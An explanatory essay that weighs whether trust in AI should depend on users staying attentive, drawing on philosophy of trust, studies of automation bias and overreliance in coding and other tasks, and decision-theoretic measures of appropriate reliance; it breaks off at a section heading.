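# Should trust in AI depend on the user's ability to stay attentive and critical?

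## What would it mean to make trust in AI conditional on the user's attention?

Clinicians sign notes that software drafted, programmers ship code that a language model wrote, and many people act on a chatbot's answer without looking further. In most of these uses, a person could check what the artificial intelligence (AI) system produced but often does not. The attention condition is the claim that people should trust an AI system only as far as they can stay attentive and critical while using it. The opposing view is that trust should depend on the system's tested reliability, whether or not the user is watching. The disagreement is older than current AI, since psychologists and engineers have studied inattentive operators of automated machinery for decades. It also matters legally, since the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people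 can oversee them effectively.

### A tired programmer

Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on her computer to reach a goal she has set. Before running certain commands, the agent displays a prompt, and she approves or refuses. She has approved several hundred this week without a problem. At half past five, when she is tired, she approves a command that is supposed to clear out a folder of old test data, but the path in the command leads to her company's live customer records.

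A programmer with a deadline may rely on an AI agent, in the sense that she acts on its output, even if she distrusts it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Philosophers disagree about what the attitude consists of. On one influential account, which C. Thi Nguyen sets out in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job, as a climber does with a rope. Trustworthiness, by contrast, covers the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that make relying on it reasonable.

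Accepting the bad command was overreliance, which means accepting output one should have rejected. If she had spent the week refusing harmless commands, that would have been underreliance, which means rejecting output one should have accepted, and she would have got less work done. Appropriate reliance means relying on the agent as much as its reliability warrants, compared with the alternatives. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other available evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Her lapse also looks like an example of this, because the evidence was in the path.

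The prompt is a small piece of human oversight, an arrangement by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Monitoring means actively looking for errors. Epistemic vigilance is less demanding and means staying ready to question a source if it shows signs of being unreliable. Other terms describe what happens to the user's own thinking. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid while staying in charge of the reasoning. Cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and Nave, means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Deskilling is the slower loss of a skill that people no longer practise because a system does the work.

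Real users behave much as she did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure shows little by itself, because most of the commands are presumably harmless and should be approved. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 testers to use the agent in a practice environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so a programmer guarding her employer's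 records might well do better, though the experiment didn't measure by how much.

Habit can build over months as well as hours. One developer in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a longitudinal study, recalled being far more cautious with the tools six months earlier. Others in the study instead found that checking took more and more of their time.

### What the condition could require

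"Can stay attentive" is ambiguous. On a lenient reading, it means that the user could notice an error. The programmer knows what a path to live data looks like, and she would probably have caught this one on a fresh morning. At half past five she still had the skill but may no longer have been in a state to use it, so even on this reading we have to decide whether to count what she can do in general or what she can do at that moment. A stricter reading requires that the user is actually paying attention. The programmer fails that test, and so does a rested expert who looks out of the window while the agent works.

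People who can check an AI's output may not intend to. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated a system that helps researchers review scientific literature. The interface gave all 63 participants the opportunity to check the system's AI-generated summaries and reports, but after a short trial, 22 said they would accept them without additional checking.

Attention is also hard to define. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that people conflate: how carefully users think they checked, what checking they visibly did, and whether they found and fixed the error. Their 36 participants completed short Python tasks with a coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. In the 71 such cases with a usable outcome, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 but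 fixed the defect in 28. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Much of the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example, and could not have exposed the defect. The tasks were artificial, and success ranged from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the overall rate means little outside the laboratory. But the pattern shows why the attention condition is hard to state precisely. Requiring users only to feel attentive would not protect them, while requiring them to catch the errors would make the condition a test of success rather than attention.

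A more workable version would require vigilance rather than constant monitoring. Dissanayake and colleagues favour something like this. They argue that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating, and that users need to recognise when to look more closely. The programmer could then skim routine prompts, as long as she would still stop to check a command to delete data.

Making trust conditional on attention also means deciding whether the individual user must be attentive or whether it is enough that someone in the organisation can check the work. Software teams already use both approaches. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analyses developers' posts on Reddit and Hacker News, found wide support for the norm that whoever submits a code change is responsible for it, whatever tool wrote it. The same developers described organisational defences, including limits on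 the size of a change and a second review by an outside team. If the condition applies to the individual user, a programmer who is too tired to check the code should not trust the AI. If it applies to the organisation, her fatigue matters less, provided a colleague reads the code before customers depend on it. But a colleague's review comes too late for a command that deletes records the moment she approves it. Colleagues also tire. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) traces a path from the heavier load on reviewers to fatigue and then to shallow or missed reviews.

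Finally, the condition can be strict or loose. "Only as far as" suggests the strict reading, in which the user's attention limits how much they should trust the system, however good its record. Attention is then necessary but not sufficient, since an alert user of a bad tool has no reason to trust it. On the loose reading, attention is one consideration among several, and a long record of reliability or an easy way to undo mistakes can make up for its absence. On the strict reading, the programmer should have stopped work when she could no longer read the prompts properly, but on the loose one she might have carried on with anything she could reverse.

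Different combinations of these choices produce very different claims. On the strongest version, nobody may trust an AI system unless they are personally attending to it at that moment. On the weakest, having somebody in the building who could spot a mistake counts somewhat in favour of trust. An objection that refutes the strongest version may not affect the weakest.

### What a person needs in order to check

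Checking an AI's output requires several things, and a user can have most of them and still be unable to do it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power over it or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation, the risks and the available remedies), self-control (including the ability to keep her attention on the task) and intentions that fit the role. They treat all four as matters of degree, with the required level depending on the context. In practice, an ordinary user needs knowledge of the subject, time, access to the basis for the output, a rested mind and the authority to overrule it.

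Knowledge of the subject is the most obvious factor. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the groups were small (six beginners, seven advanced). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Time matters because AI can produce output faster than anyone can read it. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

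Even an expert with plenty of time needs access to whatever would show that the output is right or wrong. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical documentation, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A clinician who remembers the consultation can compare the note with that memory, but a colleague who reads it a month later has only the note. Bad code can also look like good code, and 51% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

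The programmer's case depends on the need for a rested mind. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that undermine both self-control and epistemic access, and note that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. AI tools may cause some of the tiredness. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports on research that links exhaustion to using too many AI tools that need human oversight. O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt* repeats the programmer Steve Yegge's advice, a rule of thumb from experience, to work with agents for no more than four or five hours a day. Tiredness could explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, but habit could explain it equally well, since a wide-awake person can also stop reading by the fiftieth identical box.

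The last part is the authority to overrule. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Lack of authority may also weaken the other parts. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

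None of this covers willingness to check, which Sterz and colleagues include under fitting intentions. A programmer may have everything on the list and still not care about checking. The distinction matters to an employer because shorter shifts help a programmer who is too tired to check but do little for one who doesn't care.

### Advice, supervision and delegation

How much each part matters depends on what the person is using the system for. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) draws on a distinction between cooperative tasks, such as decision support, where users judge case by case how much to use the system, and delegated tasks, such as autonomous driving, where they choose whether to trust the system as a whole. For the attention condition, it helps to also separate supervising a system from delegating to it, which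 gives three kinds of use.

Someone who takes advice gets a recommendation and then decides, as a clinician does with an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message. Nothing happens until she acts, so her authority is usually secure. She is more likely to lack the knowledge, grounds or time to judge the draft. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, which works out to about 36 seconds each.

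Supervising automation is different, because the system keeps running and the person steps in only when something goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The supervisor may know the job thoroughly and have a working stop control, but she has nothing to do for hours and then too little time to understand a failure when it happens.

Delegating to an agent makes it harder to base trust on the user's attention. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes the relevant kind of agency as the ability to carry out sequences of actions over an extended period towards a user's high-level goal, without the user specifying each action in advance. The user therefore does not choose the steps and may not watch them. She may also overrule the agent too late, since doing so after it has deleted records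 does not bring them back. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four agent sessions going at once and checks them when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each item himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

The programmer has delegated a job, but the permission prompts turn it back into hundreds of small pieces of advice, each with little context. Perhaps that is the wrong place to ask for her attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate may not mean that users notice more dangers in plans, since a plan also gives them more to dislike and they may reject one over taste.

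### Two starting points

One approach bases trust on the system. Manzini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, hold that trust in an AI assistant is justified when the evidence supports it. That evidence should concern the competence of the assistant and its developer, and how well their interests and values align with the user's. It should come from the assistant's design, the organisation's practices and third-party scrutiny. In this account, users need good evidence, but their alertness is not a factor. Someone who takes this approach will also suspect that oversight by tired people gives false reassurance, and will prefer to put the effort into better testing and automatic safeguards. Anthropic used this reasoning when it made an automated check the default in August 2026, although it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

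The other starting point is the person. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) treats accepting an AI system's decisions without critical evaluation as a serious risk in itself, one that weakens independent judgment and leaves people open to manipulation. Much of its evidence comes from students and young consumers and concerns the harms of uncritical use, which doesn't show that trust without attention is never warranted. A more direct argument is that test results describe how a system performed across many past cases, while the user faces one new case and may know something about it that no tester did. The programmer, for example, knew, or could have known, which folder held the live records.

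A user may be alert when she works with an AI agent at nine in the morning and tired by half past five. If trust should depend only on the system, she has as much reason to trust the agent at the end of the day as at the start. If it should also depend on her state, she has less reason, although the software is identical. Part of the dispute depends on what the testers measured. If they tested the agent alone, its score applies however tired she is. If they tested it with an alert reviewer who caught some of its mistakes, the score measures the agent and the reviewer together, so even someone who cares only about tested reliability would have to ask how tired she is.

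## Can a person trust something and still keep an eye on it?

The attention condition requires people to stay watchful while they trust an AI system, and it isn't obvious that anyone can do both. Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot to write the answer key for a quiz on the English Civil War. It seems odd to say that she trusts the chatbot if she looks up every date in a reference book before using the key. She does trust it if she prints the key unread, but then she isn't paying attention. Anyone who defends the condition has to explain what a teacher who is both trusting and attentive would do.

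### Why trust and scrutiny seem to conflict

Much of the modern philosophy of trust follows Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), which distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Nguyen illustrates the difference with someone who walks past his door at five to twelve every day. If he uses this as his signal to go and teach, he relies on the passer-by, but he has no grounds for complaint if they don't appear one day. If they had promised to knock and didn't, he would feel betrayed, because he had trusted them.

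Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, counts Baier among the philosophers who treat trust and monitoring as opposites. Baier thought that trust could wither under scrutiny, and compared it to the air, which we notice only when it has gone. The paper quotes her definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Someone who checks up on another person is reducing that vulnerability rather than accepting it.

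Baier's account does not apply easily to a chatbot, which has neither good will nor ill will. Nguyen's does, because he thinks people can trust objects as well as each other. In the unquestioning attitude he describes, a person is disposed both to accept immediately that something will work and to dismiss questions about whether she should accept this. He presents this attitude as one of several forms of trust, and he is more confident that it exists than about the details.

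Nguyen uses the example of climbers to show how trust differs from having good evidence. A beginner halfway up a wall may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, and she is already relying on the rope to save her life. But she keeps worrying about it, so she does not yet trust it. Nguyen describes a training method from the climbing teacher Arno Ilgner in which she repeatedly jumps off from a little above her last anchor point until she is bored, then climbs slightly higher and does it again. By the end, she no longer thinks about the rope and can think about the climb.

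Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their minds are limited. Someone who questioned her memory, her calendar and the floor beneath her would have no attention left for anything else. Nguyen borrows an idea from the philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton, who hold that forming an intention spares us from deciding the same thing repeatedly. Once Nguyen has settled on a restaurant for dinner, he does not reconsider whenever his appetite shifts, though he would if the place caught fire. Trust similarly spares us from repeatedly questioning things outside us. He and his wife share a shopping list, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added the eggs or whether the software lost an item.

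The teacher has a similar reason not to look up every date, since she used the chatbot to save time. But Nguyen thinks this carries a risk, because trust saves time by removing checks that could catch errors.

The danger that people will stop monitoring AI systems they trust is central to the case against aiming for trust in AI. OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* summarises an article in which the philosopher Zanotti makes this case and gives three reasons. Many influences on trust have little to do with whether a system deserves it. Some common methods of encouraging trust are ethically questionable. And trust might lead people to rely, without monitoring, on systems whose risks are significant and often unknown. If AI needs continued monitoring and trust reduces monitoring, then developers and regulators should try to make systems trustworthy but should not try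 to make people trust them.

The third reason describes only a tendency, so some people may trust a system and still monitor it. Nguyen's account links trusting and not monitoring more tightly, since someone who is actively questioning each answer does not trust the source in his sense. But the doctors' trust in a hospital program need not end all monitoring, because the hospital's engineers can keep testing it after the doctors have stopped questioning it. Zanotti's conclusion also concerns what designers and regulators should aim for, and users may come to trust a system after a year of correct answers even if its developer makes no effort to win their trust. Applied to the attention condition, the argument would still require attention but no longer permit trust, so the teacher could use the chatbot only while she watched it.

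### Readiness to question

In *Caveat Usor*, Hauswald accepts that people can take Nguyen's unquestioning attitude towards AI, and that this kind of trust is useful. But he argues that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is, because any judgement that a system is trustworthy could be wrong. He concludes that trust should come with enough epistemic vigilance, which is a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, perhaps only temporarily, when warning signs appear.

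The reply depends on the difference between being disposed to do something and doing it. Hauswald takes the concept of vigilance from Sperber and colleagues' "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) and insists that it is a disposition to respond to signs of trouble, not an active search for them. An active search would be incompatible with trust, a point for which Hauswald cites Levy's "In Trust We Trust" (2022). A parent asleep in the next room is vigilant in this sense because she will wake if the baby cries, even though she is not listening the way a night nurse listens to a monitor.

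The teacher could be vigilant in the same way. She reads through the answer key at her usual speed, thinking about which questions are too hard for her class. When she notices that the Battle of Naseby is dated 1945, she corrects it to 1645 and goes back over the other dates. She trusts the chatbot until she sees the error, and then she suspends her trust. A teacher who was monitoring the chatbot would have checked the key against a reference book from the first line.

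Nguyen's own account allows trust to give way when there is strong enough reason to doubt. He imagines trusting a friend on film trivia, then finding good reason to think the friend is wrong about the cast of one film. He questions that claim and still accepts the rest. So a person can trust a source and sometimes question it, and the supposed contradiction in the attention condition disappears if "attentive" means vigilant.

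It is harder to say how easily a vigilant user should become suspicious. Nguyen follows the philosopher Katherine Hawley in holding that people can trust something, distrust it or do neither. He trusts the pavement, and one uneven slab does not change that. He distrusts icy ground and thinks about each step. On an average hiking path he does neither. He may walk for some time without thinking about his footing, but he is ready to start thinking about it at the first bumpy patch. A vigilant user who questions the AI at the smallest oddity treats it like the hiking path, so she does not trust it in Nguyen's sense. But if only overwhelming evidence would make her suspicious, she comes close to the blind trust that Hauswald warns against.

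Hauswald asks for a "sufficient degree" of vigilance but does not say how much is sufficient. Presumably the threshold should vary with the stakes. The teacher would not doubt the dates in the answer key because of a misspelt name, but a pharmacist might reasonably recheck a dose after seeing a misspelt drug name. A defender of the attention condition may not mind if reliance with this much vigilance falls slightly short of trust. A user who treats a chatbot like a hiking path still saves most of the effort of checking, though she loses some of the settled mind that Nguyen values because she does not resist doubts as they come up.

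A person can also search for errors without giving up trust. Nguyen imagines a scientist, Esi, who studies how unreliable human memory is and suspects that her own is no better. She still acts without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. He concludes that a person can question a source in general while trusting what it delivers in each case. Suppose a school tested its chatbot every month on fifty history questions with known answers, and the teachers accepted its answers in between. The school would be looking for errors, but no teacher would need to question the particular answer in front of her. Hauswald seems right that she cannot trust an answer while she is searching it for mistakes, but the school can still regularly test the system that produced it. Nguyen adds that doubts about a source in general may lead to doubts about particular cases, and a bad result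 in the monthly test should certainly make teachers doubt the chatbot's individual answers.

### When a failure gives no sign

Vigilance protects people only from failures that give signs they can notice. Suppose the answer key had dated the Battle of Naseby to 1644 instead of 1645. The date would look like all the others on the page, and it would still fall in the middle of the war. A teacher who knows the period well would probably catch the error, but a maths teacher covering the lesson would see no sign of it, however ready she was to become suspicious.

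This seriously limits Hauswald's reply, because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and readiness doesn't help a user to whom the two look the same. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a defect were confident that the code was correct. How often people notice errors in other kinds of AI output is an empirical question.

The same limit applies outside AI. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual's advice not to trust stiles, bridges and other wooden structures "no matter how inviting they look", unless the runner has thoroughly tested them. A rotten plank can look sound, so the advice is to slow down at anything made of wood and speed up again on the other side, rather than to rely on spotting the rot.

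A chatbot user could follow the same kind of rule. If the teacher knew that her chatbot often got the dates of battles wrong, she could check every such date and skim the rest of the key. She would choose what to check by the type of question, since she can't see the flaws in the answers themselves. This makes vigilance more useful, but she couldn't learn the rule just by reading the answers, because they all look equally good. She or someone else must have checked enough of them to find out where the errors are. This kind of vigilance therefore depends on testing, which is also what people who would base trust on a system's record want.

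Such rules can also go out of date. Nguyen points out that the way a search engine works may change without its users knowing, and that its makers build it from parts that other people are constantly revising. The same is true of a chatbot. The teacher may learn over a year that it is weak on battles and strong on Parliament, but an update could reverse this. She would then keep checking the wrong things unless she also treated news of an update as a warning sign.

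Errors can also become harder to notice as they pass from one source to the next. Nguyen observes that relying on a doctor means relying on the researchers whose work the doctor read, and on the statisticians whose methods those researchers used. Suppose an AI tool transcribes "fifteen new laptops" as "fifty new laptops" in a meeting, and a second tool summarises the transcript. Someone with the recording might notice the error, but the number would look plausible to someone who had only the summary.

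Requiring vigilance is therefore a workable version of the attention condition, but it covers a limited range of tasks. It would let people trust a system where they would notice a failure or know which kinds of cases to check. For the history specialist, that might include the whole quiz, and for the maths teacher, it might include the layout and spelling. For anything else, the user would have to monitor the system, which means looking up even dates that seem correct.

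### Distrusting part of what a system does

Users might manage better if they could trust and distrust a system at the same time, and Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that they can. A person who understands what a system can and cannot do should trust it with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it with others. Nguyen could agree, since he thinks that trust usually covers particular functions, as when he trusts his doctor on medicine but not on jazz.

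This fits a tool with a narrow purpose, such as a program that reads one type of scan, because a radiologist can see when someone has given it the wrong type. It is harder to apply to a chatbot. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that people use large language models so far outside the purpose of their training that ordinary ideas of reliability break down. A teacher types a question about Naseby and a question about an obscure skirmish into the same text box, and nothing on the screen shows when to be wary.

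Their main argument concerns a different reason for distrust. They imagine a system that estimates a person's risk of illness, which a health insurer uses to raise her premium or refuse her cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets all kinds of requirements. They argue that she may still be right to distrust it because the insurer earns more if the system overestimates her risk, because she cannot see how the system calculates her risk, or because a machine should not make such a decision at all. They think her distrust could be justified even if the insurer does not overcharge anyone.

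Staying critical, as the attention condition requires, therefore involves more than looking for mistakes. The insured woman may never see the calculation, and an accurate score could still harm her. She needs to ask who is using the system and for what purpose. This takes little continuous attention, since she can ask once, before any score arrives, and again if the insurer's practice changes. Someone who bases trust on tested reliability might reply that the software is fine and her complaint is about the insurer. Paaßen and colleagues would accept part of this, since they say that better system design cannot remove such reasons for distrust. But she has to decide how to treat the score in the setting where she meets it, and she cannot learn from an accuracy test what the insurer will do with the result.

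### Relying without trusting

Some philosophers reject the premise of this discussion because they deny that anyone can trust an AI system. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, distinguishes the objection that people should not trust AI because it is dangerous from the objection that they cannot trust it because the idea is confused. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people cannot trust AI.

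Ryan breaks trust between people into five parts. If I trust a friend to keep a secret, I am confident that she will, I believe that she is able to, and I am vulnerable if she doesn't. I may also feel betrayed if she tells someone, and I expect her to keep the secret out of goodwill or because she ought to. Ryan accepts that an AI system can satisfy the first three parts. It fails the other two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Some theories of trust leave out betrayal and motive and treat trust as a kind of prediction. AI meets their requirements, but Ryan says that they describe only reliance. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

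If Ryan is right, no amount of attention would make it possible to trust a chatbot, so the attention condition would have to say that people should *rely* on AI only as far as they can stay attentive and critical. The conflict between trusting something and watching it would then disappear, because people often watch things they rely on. The runner puts her weight on the stile and stays suspicious of it. Nguyen writes that after another driver lost control and hit him head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could no longer do so without worrying.

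Rewording the condition does not solve the teacher's problem, though. If she has stopped checking the key, the errors get through whether we say she trusts the chatbot or relies on it without monitoring. Reserving trust for people may also limit our ability to distrust things that are not agents, as *Making Trust Safe for AI?* objects. On such an account, a patient who says she distrusts a diagnostic program would be making the same mistake as one who says she trusts it, even if she had excellent reasons for caution.

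Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reject the claim that people cannot trust medical AI, arguing that trust need not be modelled on relations between humans. On their account, a physician trusts a medical AI when she is willing to rely on it without deliberately seeking more information about what it can do, for instance by monitoring it. This makes trust in AI possible, but the difficulty of combining trust with monitoring remains, because to the extent that a physician monitors the system, she does not trust it.

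Ferrario's later paper, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a matter of degree. It focuses on reliance, which it says should be appropriate, efficient, and based on what the system can actually do. On this account, trust is a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system. A user's trust is high when she monitors the system sparingly or has strong confidence in its reliability. Any reliance involves some trust, so a teacher who looks up three of the chatbot's twenty dates still trusts it to some degree. Other things being equal, she trusts it more than a colleague who looks up all twenty.

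Ferrario does not expect this to settle the dispute, and those who think trust needs goodwill will say that it changes the subject. But it does show that the attention condition could mean either checking or being ready to check. If trusting more partly means checking less, the condition cannot sensibly require people to check more as their trust grows. It makes more sense as a requirement that they stay ready to check. The teacher may leave most of the key unchecked as long as she could check it and would do so if something prompted her. How many dates she should look up anyway depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, how long each check takes and how much harm a wrong date would do.

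## How much reliance is appropriate, and when is checking worth its cost?

The teacher can only guess how many dates to look up, because she can't put a dollar figure on a wrong answer on a quiz. The calculation is easier when mistakes cost money. Suppose a bookkeeper pays her company's suppliers with the help of an AI system that reads each invoice and recommends paying or holding it. It sometimes recommends paying a duplicate invoice or holding a valid one. The bookkeeper makes the final decision, and she wants to know how often to follow the recommendation and whether she gains anything by reading the invoices herself.

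### Calibrated trust

One answer is that a user's trust should match what the system can do. In their influential review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call this match calibration. They plot trust against the automation's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed overtrust when they failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

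Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how closely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A bookkeeper who trusts a 99% accurate system barely more than an 80% accurate one has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how much her trust depends on the particular function. For example, she might trust the AI to read totals but not to notice duplicates.

Calibration describes trust rather than reliance, though, and it doesn't settle which of the AI's answers to rely on. The bookkeeper may know that the AI is right about 95% of invoices and still have no idea which ones it gets wrong.

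### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure behaviour case by case. People must answer before they see the advice. A bookkeeper, for example, marks an invoice "pay" or "hold", sees the AI's recommendation, then keeps or changes her answer. Without her first answer, nobody could tell whether she got the invoice right by following the AI or would have got it right anyway.

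When her first answer differs from the advice, there are four possible outcomes:

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |

The top half of the table gives a measure called relative AI reliance (RAIR), and the bottom half gives relative self-reliance (RSR):

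RAIR = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases where she was wrong at first and the advice was right

RSR = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would switch her answer exactly when she should. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to manage this, because some AI errors are random and have no pattern to detect. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where her first answer matches the advice, since those cases can't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

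Researchers have not settled on these measures. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed use this approach. Another 10 count whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. The remaining two focus on the AI's influence over people and class a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "beneficial over-reliance". So the bookkeeper's decision to take good advice can count as a success in one study and a kind of overreliance in another.

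Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's. Participants who saw only the AI's answer had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's answer. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, while their RSR was about the same, at 69.5%.

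Participants gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and to right advice 29.6% of the time. People who switched at random on three disagreements in ten would score about the same. The two rates come from different reviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people were largely able to recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. The highlighting may have helped a little, since participants who saw it gave in to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, although the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant.

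### Good decisions that turn out badly

Suppose the bookkeeper knows that the AI is right far more often than she is about invoices from new suppliers. She disagrees with it about one of these invoices but follows its advice, which turns out to be wrong. She made a good choice given what she knew, even though it counts as overreliance in the table.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right confuses two tasks. A person has to form an accurate belief about how likely the AI is to be right, and then make the best decision given that belief. If her beliefs are wrong, she may need to see the system's accuracy figures or better explanations. If her beliefs are right and she still decides badly, she may have misunderstood how serious each kind of mistake is, or the researchers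 may have weighed the mistakes differently than she does.

Judging reliance by outcomes can also lead to contradictory conclusions. If a person using an AI does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone, she seems to have relied on it too little. But when researchers examine her mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she relied on it too much.

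The hotel experiment has a version of this problem. Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that the AI got only half of them right, and participants working alone got 55% right. A participant who knew this would have had good reason to keep her own answer in most disagreements, but the measure counts it as underreliance whenever she kept a wrong answer and the AI's advice was right.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which the person goes with the AI's answer. The appropriate level is that of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's answer and the AI's, and always picks the answer with the better expected payoff. Anyone who follows the AI more often than this decision-maker overrelies, and anyone who follows it less often underrelies.

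Suppose two bookkeepers, Dana and Owen, each disagree with the AI about 100 invoices. Fifty are from new suppliers, and the AI is right about 40 of those. The other 50 are from suppliers the bookkeepers have dealt with for years, and there the AI is right about only 20 and the bookkeepers are right about 30. The rational decision-maker in their account follows the AI on new suppliers and her own judgement on old ones, and gets 40 + 30 = 70 right. Always following the AI would get 60 right.

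Dana follows the AI in 50 disagreements, which is the appropriate number, but she picks them at random and gets only 50 answers right. Owen follows it in 80, which is far too many, but those 80 include all the new suppliers, and the 20 where he keeps his own answer are all old ones. He gets 64 right, made up of 40 on new suppliers, 12 on old suppliers where he follows the AI, and 12 on old suppliers where he keeps his own answer. A manager who looked only at how often they accept the AI's advice would rate Dana above Owen.

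Guo and colleagues separate the two failings like this:

Reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ Δ

R is the rational decision-maker's score. Rm is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does, and B is the person's actual score. Δ is the gap between R and the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. Here Δ is 70 − 60 = 10. Dana's loss is 20 invoices, or twice Δ, and is all discrimination loss. Owen's loss is 0.6 of Δ and is all reliance loss.

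When they applied this to earlier experiments, some of the original interpretations looked doubtful. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people overrelied, but this lowered their results very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than participants at spotting fake reviews that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from people's opinions, and participants could hardly have improved on the AI however carefully they read.

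The method has two limits. Every review or exam question is different, so researchers have to estimate what a rational decision-maker could have known, and the estimate that Guo and colleagues mainly used tends to overstate how well she could do. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate. The rational decision-maker also has to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. This works for a choice between "pay" and "hold", but it leaves out cases where a writer considers a chatbot's bad paragraph and her own, then writes a third that is better than either.

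### Why more agreement can look like better judgement

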